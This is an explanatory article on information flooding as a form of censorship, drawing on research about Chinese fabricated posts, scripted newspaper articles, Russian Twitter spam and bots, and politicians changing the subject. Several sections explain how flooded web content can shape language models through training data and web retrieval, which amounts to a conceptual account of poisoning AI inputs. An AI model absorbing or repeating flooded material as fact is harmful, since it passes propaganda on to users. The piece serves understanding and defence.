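# Information flooding as a means of control, and what it does to AI training data

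## What is information flooding?

Information flooding is a way of controlling what the public knows by adding material instead of removing it. A government, party or company publishes so much that unwelcome information becomes hard to find, notice or believe, even though it remains available. The practice is older than the internet, but much of the research on it dates from the 2010s and concerns China and Russia. Flooding also matters for artificial intelligence, because the programs behind chatbots learn from the web and search it, so they take in some of what is published there.

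In one case, a Chinese local government wanted a controversial plant for making paraxylene, a raw material of polyester. Officials contacted as many newspapers as they could, got them to support the plant, and gave them scientific studies arguing that it would do minimal environmental damage. They also hired experts who shared their view to post in online forums. None of these steps involved deleting objections. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014), a Harvard dissertation in political science, takes the case from Chinese propaganda documents of 2011. The documents treat it as a success because the favourable material overpowered the online opposition or appeared before it. This is the propagandists' own account, so it is better evidence of what they did than of what residents came to think.

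### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three methods, first in the dissertation and then in the 2018 book *Censored*.

Fear is punishment or the threat of it. In 2013 the Chinese authorities detained a middle-school pupil who had claimed that police in Gansu province were complicit in a death at a karaoke bar. Fear only works if people know that a rule exists and is enforced, and telling them draws attention to the forbidden subject. For *Censored*, Roberts compared matched pairs of Chinese social media users who had written similar posts. Users whose posts the censors removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic than those whose posts stayed up. In an interview with The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, Roberts said that the Chinese government still uses fear on journalists and activists but prefers less visible methods for most of the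 public.

Friction makes information slower or harder to reach without forbidding it. The US embassy in Beijing measured the city's air pollution every hour and posted the readings on Twitter, which China blocked. Anyone in Beijing could have read them through a virtual private network, software that gets around the block, but very few people did. *Censored* reports a 2015 survey of Chinese city residents in which only 5% had ever got round the national firewall. The others mostly found it inconvenient, did not know how, or saw no reason to, and few were deterred by fear.

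Roberts treats readers as people with little time who mostly take what is easy to get, so whether they read an unwelcome item depends on how much time and effort it takes compared with everything else they could be reading. Flooding makes the alternatives easier to get, while friction makes the unwelcome item harder to get. The Chinese government did both with the air pollution data. It blocked the embassy's numbers and published its own, which were consistently lower.

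Flooding is useful to a censor because it does not draw attention to what it hides. It also works better in a crisis, when people want news badly enough to put up with friction. It can be used in democracies too, where laws protecting free speech limit the other two methods, as Roberts told The Monkey Cage.

The scope of the term is less settled. The dissertation counts anything as flooding if it makes information easier to get by gathering it together and putting it in people's way. That would include most advertising, as well as a Boston billboard with a running count of children killed by guns, which is one of Roberts's own examples of easy-to-get information. *Flooding the Zone*, a paper that simulates the tactic on a computer, limits the term to information that is irrelevant to an important issue or distracts from it. That would exclude the chemical plant example, since the studies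 were about the plant. A workable definition between the two is that flooding means publishing so much material that unwelcome information becomes hard to find, notice or believe, which the billboard does not do.

Scholars also disagree about whether flooding is censorship. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the research, Talgatova (2026) divides the methods of authoritarian governments into those that suppress information and those that produce it. She classifies flooding as production, alongside propaganda, but acknowledges that it can hide a story without removing it. The distinction matters a good deal in law, because guarantees of free speech mostly forbid suppression, though it makes little difference to a reader who never sees the story.

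### Where the idea came from

Governments drowned out speech long before anyone wrote about online flooding. From 1948, the Soviet authorities jammed Western radio stations by filling their frequencies with mechanical sounds or repetitive music, as Georgiev recounts in a thesis on the broadcasts. The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco later contrasted censorship by silence with "censorship by noise" (the English wording given in *Casual writings*, 2011). He illustrated the two with the old and new meanings of the word *velina*, which was once an instruction from the Fascist propaganda ministry to the newspapers and later a dancer on a satirical television show. In Eco's view, people stop discussing a scandal when there is a great deal of talk about other things on television.

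Three years later, Roberts's dissertation made this sort of observation measurable. For instance, it tracked how Chinese provincial newspapers picked up and dropped official slogans as leaders changed, and how often the slogans then appeared on blogs.

Research on Russia found a different pattern. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, describes a large, fast, continuous and repetitive stream of messages, sent through many channels at once with no regard for truth and no commitment to consistency. Someone trying to win an argument would normally avoid contradicting themselves.

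In 2017 the legal scholar Tim Wu applied the idea to American constitutional law in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts developed their reading of it in response to a government that punished speakers. During the First World War the federal government prosecuted dissenters and ran a propaganda committee of more than 150,000 people. The judges whose opinions later became the doctrine objected to the prosecutions but not to the propaganda, though Wu thinks the propaganda probably had more influence on wartime speech. Publishing now costs almost nothing and listeners' attention is scarce, so speech is itself used to drown out other speech. In Wu's view, the doctrine offers little protection against this, because a flood is usually either private speech or the government's own.

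In early 2018 Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist, said that the way to deal with the media was "to flood the zone with shit". *Flooded Zone* connects this remark with both Russian disinformation and Chinese distraction. Coppins (2020) then popularised the phrase "censorship through noise", crediting it to scholars, in the Atlantic article *The Billion-Dollar Disinformation Campaign to Reelect the President*. By this point writers were using much the same words for the Chinese and Russian practices, which causes confusion because the two do not always have the same aim.

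### Three aims, and how they differ from persuasion

A flood meant to distract works by drawing readers' attention to another subject. Its contents can be true, pleasant and irrelevant. Most of the comments that the Chinese government fabricates on social media, for example, praise the country and avoid controversy. In *Censored*, Roberts analyses leaked emails from a local propaganda department, which show officials trying to prevent debates, with little interest in winning them.

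Drowning out hides a message without changing the subject. The flood fills the same frequency, forum or page of search results as the unwelcome message, so that even people looking for the message cannot pick it out. Soviet jamming is the purest example, because mechanical noise has no content to agree or disagree with. Chinese officials did something similar with arguments when they sent experts into the forums.

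The remaining aim is to make people doubt everything. Readers may well find the unwelcome fact, but they stop trusting it along with the rest. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Wu quotes, found that critics of the Turkish government faced a surge of attacks on their credibility, some reasonable and some plainly false. The goal, on Tufekci's account, was to overwhelm people until they "give up trying to figure out what the truth might be". Coppins felt a mild version of this after setting up a Facebook account to follow Trump's campaign. *The New Propaganda* (Godfrey, 2020) reproduces a passage in which Coppins reports that the campaign's claims never became convincing, but that the truth on any subject became harder to find. This is one journalist's impression, but it illustrates how a flood could succeed without convincing people of anything false.

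Persuading people with propaganda is harder than flooding them with information, because persuasion fails if the audience rejects the claim. Contradictory versions also make the claim less convincing. A flood meant to distract can work even if nobody believes or remembers the posts, and one meant to spread doubt may benefit from contradictions, because each new version gives readers more to sort out. Josh Goldstein, a researcher on propaganda, says in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* that state-backed campaigns sometimes aim to make people disengage from a topic altogether rather than change their minds about it.

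Actual campaigns mix these aims. The officials with the chemical plant presumably hoped both that some readers would believe the studies and that the objections would get lost. The distinction matters when someone tries to measure a campaign's results. A poll finding that hardly anyone believed a set of posts is good evidence that the posts failed to persuade, but almost no evidence about whether they distracted people.

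### How a language model takes in text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model learns from a collection of text called its training corpus. A large model's corpus contains trillions of tokens, much of it from the web, and many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

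Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The model predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a corpus of N tokens, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

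L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the earlier ones (in practice, only a limited window of them). The formula doesn't take account of whether the text is true. Each copy of a sentence adds its own terms to the sum, so a sentence that appears ten thousand times in the corpus affects the weights far more often than one that appears once, unless the developers remove duplicates first. This is the basic reason to suspect that volume alone might influence models as well as readers. Experiments have to determine how large the effect is in practice.

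After pretraining, a model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. This can change how the model talks about a subject, or teach it to refuse to discuss the subject, without necessarily erasing what it learned in pretraining.

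Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developers train the model again, but text from the web can still reach the model through retrieval. Many assistants run a web search when a user asks something and copy passages from the results into the model's input before it writes its answer.

Suppose the Chinese officials' articles are still online, and someone asks a chatbot whether paraxylene plants are safe. The articles might shape the answer because they were in the training data or because the chatbot found them through a web search. An article can affect the model's weights only if it is online before the developers collect the training data. Its effect may take months to appear in a product and can last until the next round of training. An article found through search can affect answers the day it is published, provided the search engine ranks it highly, and its influence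 ends when the search engine drops it. The user often can't tell from the answer alone whether the articles influenced it through training or search. Asking again with web search switched off helps, though the two answers may differ for other reasons.

A flood therefore has two audiences, people and models. People come across it in newspapers, social media feeds and search results, usually in a hurry. Models take it in as training text or retrieved pages, and may then repeat it to people who never saw the original. How much someone published, how much of it got through, and how much it changed what people or models say are separate quantities, so someone can publish a very large amount and change almost nothing.

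## Why does flooding work when nothing has been removed?

Flooding works because readers have little time. The more material they have to get through to reach an item the flooder wants hidden, the more of them stop early or never start. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) points out that even people with no psychological biases would run out of attention.

Small obstacles can put people off. Google's market research, which Roberts cites, found that slowing search by 400 milliseconds reduced the number of searches by 0.44%. In 2010, after Google stopped censoring its results in China, the government let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter that year to 3% in 2013. The delays were probably not the only cause, since the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong site, and some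 observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese competitor Baidu. But most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese services, and many did not know the government was causing the delays.

An experiment in Beijing shows how little people look for political news, even when they can get past censorship for free. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) studied 1,800 university students, some of whom received free tools for getting round the national firewall for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, some students also received encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with small rewards. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access. But they read only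 a little. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that time on the Chinese edition of the New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear was unlikely to have kept them away. Although the experiment was about a firewall rather than flooding, it suggests that flooding mostly has to discourage people who barely want the information and don't know what they are missing.

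A flood also gives people little to resent. In *Displacement, Not Obstruction*, bin Oslan and Şener (2025) note that in earlier models of censorship, citizens who see no bad news at all infer that someone is censoring it. A flood leaves no such gap. Someone who fails to find a report among thousands of posts may blame the search engine or decide there was nothing to find.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that g genuine items about a scandal are online along with m items of noise, and that a reader picks k items at random. The chance of seeing at least one genuine item is:

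P = 1 − (1 − g/(g + m))ᵏ

Each pick has a g/(g + m) chance of being genuine. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the pick is noise, and raising the result to the power k gives the chance that all k picks are noise. The table keeps g at 100 and compares a casual reader, who reads 10 items, with a determined one, who reads 100.

| Noise items | Casual reader (10 items) | Determined reader (100 items) |
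|---|---|---|
| 900 | 65% | over 99% |
| 9,900 | 10% | 63% |
| 99,900 | 1% | 10% |
| 9,900, with a filter that removes 90% of them | 62% | over 99% |

All 100 genuine items are online in every row. With 9,900 noise items, most determined readers still find a genuine item, but most casual readers do not. The filter undoes almost all of the damage, even though it leaves 990 noise items in place.

Real readers don't pick at random, so the formula is incomplete. Ranking can matter more than volume, since ten posts at the top of the search results may hide a report better than thousands that nobody sees. The formula also ignores whether a reader who sees the genuine item believes it. Someone who searches for a particular factory by name draws from only part of the pool.

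Noise can do even more harm when it blurs the evidence itself. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) models each observation as a mixture of the truth and random error. If the random error doubles, reaching the same certainty takes four times as long, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

### The dictator's dilemma

The difference between casual and determined readers is useful to an authoritarian government, which faces a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. Roberts describes two forms of it in an interview, *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020). Too much repression can backfire, and it can also stop the government from learning what people are unhappy about. For example, China's central government needs that information to find corruption in the provinces. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*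 (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021) includes the second problem in a formal model, where bad news that the government blocks reaches neither the citizen nor the government. The government therefore limits censorship so that it knows when force is worth using.

Roberts argues that friction and flooding ease both problems. Few people notice the censorship, and complaints keep coming in. Officials may also find the complaints more easily than the public does, since they can check which posts they paid for. Determined people still get the information they want, but they have trouble reaching those who never saw it and are not looking for it. Roberts's evidence for this is mostly about what people read. In the interview, Roberts acknowledged not being able to say much about the effect on opinions or actions.

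*Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) argues that a small barrier can serve a regime better than total censorship. In a simplified version of its example, half the citizens are supporters, who obey unless they hear bad news about the regime. The other half are opponents, who obey only if they hear good news from an independent source. The news is equally likely to be good or bad. Under total censorship, only the supporters obey, which is 50% of citizens. With free access, everyone obeys when the news is good and nobody does when it is bad, so the average is again 50%. If there is a small barrier that only opponents will bother to get past, the supporters don't hear the news and always obey, while the opponents obey half the time, so the average rises to 75%.

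This works only if opponents want access to independent news more than supporters do, and if that news sometimes favours the regime. For example, American reports on gun violence in the United States might favour China's government. The barrier in the model is a firewall, but the argument would also apply to a flood if opponents were more willing than supporters to search through it.

Other news sources can make the censor's job easier, according to bin Oslan and Şener. Suppose an established newspaper would uncover a case of wrongdoing 80% of the time, and a small free website 50% of the time. For someone who already reads the website, the newspaper adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of learning about the wrongdoing, if the two outlets make their discoveries independently. A smaller obstacle is then enough to make that reader give up the newspaper, even if the government has no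 control over the website.

### Repetition, and doubt about other people

Flooding may affect what people believe as well as keep them from finding something. People tend to rate a claim as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers read some statements and later judge the truth of a longer list that includes them. On average they rate the repeated statements as somewhat truer, even when the statements are false. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Flooding could have this effect if it repeats one claim, but not if the posts are unrelated.

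Roberts thinks that Chinese citizens absorb official slogans without trying and then pass them on. A Google search done for the dissertation found about 71,000 mentions of "harmonious society" and 106,000 of "scientific development outlook" on blogs hosted by the Chinese company Sina. The counts are evidence that bloggers repeated the slogans, but not that they believed them, since some may have been joking or working for the government.

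A flood can also make people unsure what others know. Protesting alone is dangerous, so people considering it have to guess how many others would join them. If a report is on every front page, each reader can assume that their neighbours have seen it. In a flood, even someone who finds the report has little reason to assume that. In the worked example, if two casual readers choose what to read independently, the chance that each has seen a genuine item falls from 42% to about 1% as the noise grows from 900 items to 9,900.

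The flood may also make the government look more popular than it is, which is part of what Talgatova means by "shaping perceived social consensus". Some experimental evidence from China supports this. When internet users there saw state propaganda, their estimates of other people's support for the government rose more than their own support did.

Gans (2025), in *Controlling Collective Attention*, models how flooding prevents citizens from coordinating. Citizens in the model interpret the same data differently, and they disagree most when a politician spreads a limited amount of information thinly over many issues. This disagreement stops them from acting together to hold the politician to account. Politicians with something to hide therefore flood, while those with good news about themselves disclose an intermediate amount. In some outcomes, every politician publishes a great deal of shallow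 information, which Gans calls "transparency theater". As with the other formal models, these results depend on assumptions that still have to be checked against real politicians.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

Some propaganda seems too crude to persuade anyone. In a 2015 article, *Propaganda as Signaling*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that governments often use propaganda to show how strong they are. Many Chinese viewers ridicule the state television news, but the government can still broadcast it to the whole country at seven every evening. A 2015 blog post about the article, also called *Propaganda as Signaling*, compares this with Trajan's Column in Rome, using an argument by the French historian Paul Veyne. The column has 184 carved scenes of a military conquest, most of them too high up to make out from the ground. In Veyne's view, its size and excess displayed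 the emperor's power.

Huang's evidence came from students taking compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Only 8% said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. The blog post raises the possibility that the students who remembered more were better at judging how strong the government was. "HF" pointed out in a reply that the analysis compared students with similar academic standing. That helps, but students with similar marks can still differ in how much they know about politics.

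*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) reports a later experiment that avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In it, 598 people in China took an online survey. Some first read one of three pieces of propaganda: a poem idolising Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a businessman who had criticised the government, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's new year gala. On average, those who read propaganda had a worse opinion of the country and its government than those who read none. They were also less willing to protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The gala report alone did not clearly change opinions. It seems to have reduced willingness to protest too, but the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

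These were survey answers rather than decisions about a real protest. Reminding people of the government's power might also have made them more careful about admitting they would protest, although they were willing to criticise the government in the same survey.

Propaganda can signal strength only if people notice it and know who is behind it, whereas distraction usually works better if they don't. Huang's signalling account therefore fits slogans on posters better than comments by paid writers posing as ordinary users. Gehlbach and colleagues explain crude propaganda differently. In their model, citizens learn nothing from it, and the government doesn't need them to because it relies on censorship and force instead.

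### When flooding fails

People search harder when their own safety is at stake. Roberts told Chen that more people in China got round the firewall during the Covid-19 pandemic. They may also do so when the government blocks something they enjoy. After it suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many people began using virtual private networks. *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an article from APARC, a Stanford research centre, describes how these new users soon moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites.

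These examples are about the firewall. In a flood, people who search harder also come across more of the noise. In the worked example with 9,900 noise items, reading 100 items instead of 10 raises the chance of success from 10% to 63%, but the government can bring that chance back down to 10% by publishing about ten times as much noise.

A trusted intermediary can do the searching for everyone. Roberts describes how Green Beagle, an organisation that collects pollution data, began posting the US embassy's readings in January 2012 on a website that the Chinese authorities had not blocked. It also encouraged Beijing residents to buy their own monitors. The government received more than 1,500 petitions for better data that month, and announced that it would release such data in 2016. The official figures had already been online, but residents could now compare them with the embassy's without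 special software.

Hearing news from friends is a weaker substitute for reading it. In Chen and Yang's experiment, when a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to inform most of the student population, given how few students had access to foreign news.

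Lack of interest in the news can also weaken a flood that is meant to deliver a message. In Sonin's formal model (*Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, 2025), manipulation has less impact when following the news takes a lot of effort and little of it spreads from person to person.

People may find out about the flood. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) reports that users who think censors are actively promoting false information are motivated to get round the censorship and check. Some of the Gmail users in Roberts's interviews kept using the service in protest because they knew why it was slow. But discovery may not much weaken a flood meant to spread doubt, since people who know that fake posts are everywhere may stop trusting the genuine ones too.

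## Who has used flooding, and what did it achieve?

Governments or their supporters in China, Russia and Venezuela have published large amounts of distracting material at tense moments, and some politicians in democracies may have done the same. Researchers can estimate how much several of them published, but know less about how many people saw it and very little about whether it changed what anyone believed or did.

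### Cheerful posts in China

The most detailed evidence comes from a leak in December 2014, when an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found 43,757 social media posts in the emails. Government employees had written almost all of them while posing as ordinary citizens, and had sent copies to the office to claim credit. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) a post. King and colleagues found no sign of such payments, and think the posting was probably part of the employees' jobs.

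The researchers read a random sample of 200 of these writers' posts and found none that argued about a controversial issue or taunted a foreign country, although journalists and most scholars had assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the full set of posts was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotes and expressions of gratitude, and another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The public seems to have suspected the wrong people, because in the researchers' sample of posts by people whom social media users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65% argued or taunted.

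The employees might have reported only their blandest posts to the office. To check, King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from the accounts named in the leak, whether or not the owners had reported them. Cheerleading's share was lower, at 51%, but argument still made up only 6%. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 other counties and looked for similar accounts, which they defined as those that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded the county government's posts. Cheerleading made up 64% of these accounts' posts.

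Those two rules could also catch real people who like their local government, so the researchers posed as ordinary users and asked the account owners, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of official "online commenting". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known writers from the leak and 19% of people who were almost certainly not involved. However, only 6.5% of the people they contacted replied.

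### Where the figure of 448 million comes from

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They reached this number by scaling up from Zhanggong:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts from one year | counted | 30,215 |
| All fabricated posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
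| Posts in Jiangxi, the surrounding province | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The second step adjusts for posts missing from the leak. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for propaganda, and just 202 of them appeared in the emails. The later steps assume that other places fabricate posts at the same rate per internet user, which is a large assumption to base on one district, especially one with an unusual revolutionary history.

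The calculation also uses two different numbers for Jiangxi's internet users, 20.05 million and then 14.68 million, which raises the rate per user by more than a third. Applying Zhanggong's rate to the whole country would give about 328 million posts, so the estimate is best read as "several hundred million".

Even 448 million posts are a small part of Chinese social media. Just over half of them went on government websites, where they may have made up a large share of the comments. The other 212 million went on commercial sites, among about 80 billion posts a year, or roughly one in 380. (The article's figure of one in 178 also counts the posts on government sites.) So few posts would hide almost nothing if they were spread evenly over the year.

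The writers published their posts in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the far western region of Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. pointing out three popular posts about the violence. By 8:00 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. Another 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, the region's capital.

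King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protests. The Shanshan emails are good evidence for this, because the office mentioned the riots and then posted about something else. Other bursts are harder to interpret. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came at Tomb Sweeping Day and praised veterans and martyrs. The festival has been a focus for protest, and the authorities had told local governments to be vigilant. But it is also a day for honouring the dead, so a propaganda office would probably have posted about martyrs anyway.

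King and colleagues measured the government's posts, but they acknowledge that they could not quantify how distracting those posts were. Their study is strong evidence about what the government published and fairly good evidence about why, but it doesn't show that the strategy worked.

### Articles that newspapers have to print

The Chinese government also sends newspapers finished articles and orders them to publish the text. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this scripted propaganda in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. According to SCCEI's research brief on the work, *Speaking with One Voice*, they searched 11 million articles from 46 newspapers for near-identical texts that at least ten papers had printed on the same day. Newspapers also share ordinary agency copy, such as weather reports and football results, but it rarely appears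 in so many papers at once. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

On 90% of days from 2012 to 2022, the vast majority of Communist Party newspapers carried scripted articles. On especially sensitive days, up to 30% of articles in major newspapers were scripted. The scripted share rose most on the front pages of party papers, from about 5% to about 20%. Across the whole paper, it rose only from 6.1% to 7.8%, by SCCEI's figures. The government therefore gained more in prominence than in volume, and prominence probably matters more to readers who only glance at the front page. Newspapers also made fewer changes to the scripts over time.

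Scripting doesn't always amount to flooding. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 outbreak, a larger set of 708 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, nearly all of them scripted, even though searches on Baidu showed that public interest was growing. After the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, the papers published 10,000 to 15,000 articles a day. In the early weeks, then, the government kept coverage scarce.

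Waight and colleagues measured what newspapers printed, so their work is also mainly about output. SCCEI's brief comes a little closer to measuring exposure. It reports that about 10% of the headline articles on the homepage of Sina, a popular news website, were scripted from 2012 to 2019. *State media control influences large language models* later used state-scripted news to study language models.

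*Seeing the State*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, reports three online experiments in China on whether readers notice when an article is scripted. In the first, people read scripted and unscripted articles about the same event and could tell which were which. In the second, people were equally interested in both kinds, which suggests that readers in the first were not just picking out the duller article. The third repeated the first result with a more representative set of articles.

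The results are consistent with Huang's signalling account, since many readers seem to recognise propaganda. They also suggest that a flood that relies on passing for ordinary journalism may fool fewer people than its sponsors hope. But readers in an experiment pay attention because someone has asked them to, and they may be less alert in everyday reading. The experiments measured recognition and interest, so they don't show whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

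### Spam after Russia's 2011 election

After Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, protesters gathered on Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square. They and their opponents discussed the events on Twitter using hashtags. Over two days, someone used 25,860 fake accounts to send 440,793 tweets, many of them incomprehensible and some jeering at the opposition. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012) analysed the attack using Twitter's records in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*. The fake accounts outnumbered the 20,986 genuine ones that used the same hashtags, and sent about a third of the two groups' tweets. At the peak they sent 1,846 tweets a minute.

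The attackers probably bought the accounts from a business that supplies spammers. Thomas and colleagues found about 975,000 accounts with the same registration patterns, most of which had never tweeted or followed anyone. Only 1% of logins to the attacking accounts came from Russia, compared with 56% for genuine users, and many seem to have come from hacked computers around the world. The accounts followed one another in a single network that dated back to May, which suggests that one party controlled them all, but Thomas and colleagues could not establish who. The content favoured the Kremlin, but a supporter with some money could have bought the same service.

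These records also show that sending many tweets doesn't mean many people will see them. Between May and the attack, the accounts sent nearly 1.8 million tweets, about four times as many as in the attack itself. These earlier tweets had no hashtags and the accounts had no genuine followers, so they had no audience. The December attack reached people because it used hashtags they were already searching for. The Pravda network, a newer group of Russian websites, also has almost no human readers, but its articles may still reach people through chatbots.

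Unusually, the researchers could see what Twitter returned for each search. Users could sort results by time, with the newest tweets first, or by relevance, which favoured popular tweets and people close to the searcher's own network. Relevance was the default, and people used it for 1.1 million searches on the attacked hashtags, compared with about 233,000 sorted by time. Results sorted by relevance contained 53% fewer spam tweets than those sorted by time. Among the five most recent results at the top of the page, the reduction was 64%. Ranking by relevance therefore gave most searchers some protection, much like the filter in the earlier worked example, but it was far from complete. These figures count every tweet returned, even those the user never scrolled down to.

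Nobody measured whether the spam affected the protests. The nearest evidence comes from *Online Social Media and Political Awareness in Authoritarian Regimes* (Reuter and Szakonyi, 2012), which used a survey about the same election to compare users of different social networks. People who used Twitter or Facebook were more likely to think there had been electoral fraud, while using the Russian networks VKontakte or Odnoklassniki made no difference. Reuter and Szakonyi attribute this to opposition leaders being active on the American sites. The spam evidently did not stop Twitter users from hearing about fraud, but it may still have reduced how much they heard. The survey cannot rule this out, since it does not show what they would have thought without the spam.

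In Mexico, a similar attack could hide a subject in a different way. First Draft's *Sockpuppets and spambots* describes how thousands of accounts filled protest hashtags with nonsense, which triggered Twitter's spam defences and removed the hashtags from the list of trending topics. The attack could therefore work even if nobody read the posts. As in Russia, it is hard to be certain who was responsible.

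### Russian bots from 2015 to 2018

Bots, accounts that a computer program controls, later became a routine part of Russian political Twitter. In *Why Botter* (2022), Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues collected about 32 million tweets on Russian politics from 2015 to 2018. To find bots, they trained software on accounts that people had labelled as human or automated. They then compared what 1,516 clearly pro-government bots did on days with a street protest of at least 1,000 people and on days when 15 opposition and independent accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual.

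The average bot sent about one extra tweet a day when the opposition was busy online (roughly 1,500 across all 1,516 bots) and about a quarter of a tweet extra during a street protest (roughly 400 in total). Stukal and colleagues conclude that the bots were mainly meant to control what people discussed online, and secondarily to keep people off the streets. The effects are small, but the real response was probably larger, because the bot-detection software was conservative and would have missed the most convincing bots.

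It isn't clear that the Kremlin ran these bots. Stukal and colleagues point out that politicians and businesspeople might deploy them to show their loyalty and win favours. Regional officials, under pressure to be active on social media, might use them to improve their figures. People with these motives need their superiors to notice the tweets, whether or not the public does. The same may be true of the employees in Zhanggong, who sent their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit. If so, some of the posts in a flood are made to impress superiors, and the number of posts is a poor measure of how well the flood distracts the public.

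The opposition used bots too. Earlier research cited in the article found that only 27% of the bots in Russian political Twitter were pro-government, while 24% seemed friendly to the opposition and the rest were neutral. Counting every bot as the government's would have overstated the number of pro-government bots nearly fourfold.

### Politicians who change the subject

Flooding can be done openly. *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (Munger et al., 2019) examined Venezuelan legislators' tweets during the 2014 protests against President Nicolás Maduro, using software that sorts tweets into topics by the words they contain. Opposition legislators concentrated on the protests and the complaints behind them, while the government's legislators raised many unrelated subjects. This fits a strategy of distraction, but people in government also have more to tweet about, such as new programmes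 and official events. The study did not test whether Venezuelans paid less attention to the protests as a result.

In the United States, Steve Bannon's remark about flooding the zone is an unusually frank statement of intent, but it can't show that any particular announcement was part of a plan. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) compared Donald Trump's tweets during the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election with coverage of the investigation in the New York Times and on ABC's evening news. When there was more coverage, Trump tweeted more about subjects such as jobs, China and immigration. Increases in these tweets were followed by less coverage of the investigation the next day. The researchers found no such pattern for unrelated news topics used as a comparison.

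This study goes further than most research on flooding because it looks at what editors did afterwards, but it does not measure what readers came to believe. The timing is also weak evidence of intent, because a president who is annoyed by the news might turn to favourite subjects out of habit rather than to distract anyone. Heavy coverage of a story also tends to die down by itself, so the result depends on how well the statistical model allows for that.

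### The spam that may have been a coincidence

In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in several Chinese cities. People who searched Twitter for the cities' names in Chinese found page after page of adverts for escorts and gambling. Some researchers and journalists accused the Chinese government of trying to hide the protests, but later analysis cast doubt on this because similar spam had been filling the same searches before the protests began. Commercial spammers had an obvious reason to use the names of big cities, since potential customers search for them.

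Genuine reports of the protests were just as hard to find, whoever had posted the adverts. But seeing spam in search results during a crisis isn't enough to infer a campaign. If the amount of spam was much the same as before, the main change was in the number of people searching. There is stronger evidence of a campaign in the 2011 attack in Russia. Most of the fake accounts that existed in the month before the attack had been dormant, then suddenly began to use the protesters' hashtags, and some of their messages were political.

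### Did anyone change their mind?

Evidence about effects on belief and action comes mostly from research on propaganda in general, and the results vary widely. Talgatova quotes an earlier review which concluded that "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found", including cases where information control led to more protest. The long-term effects remain unknown.

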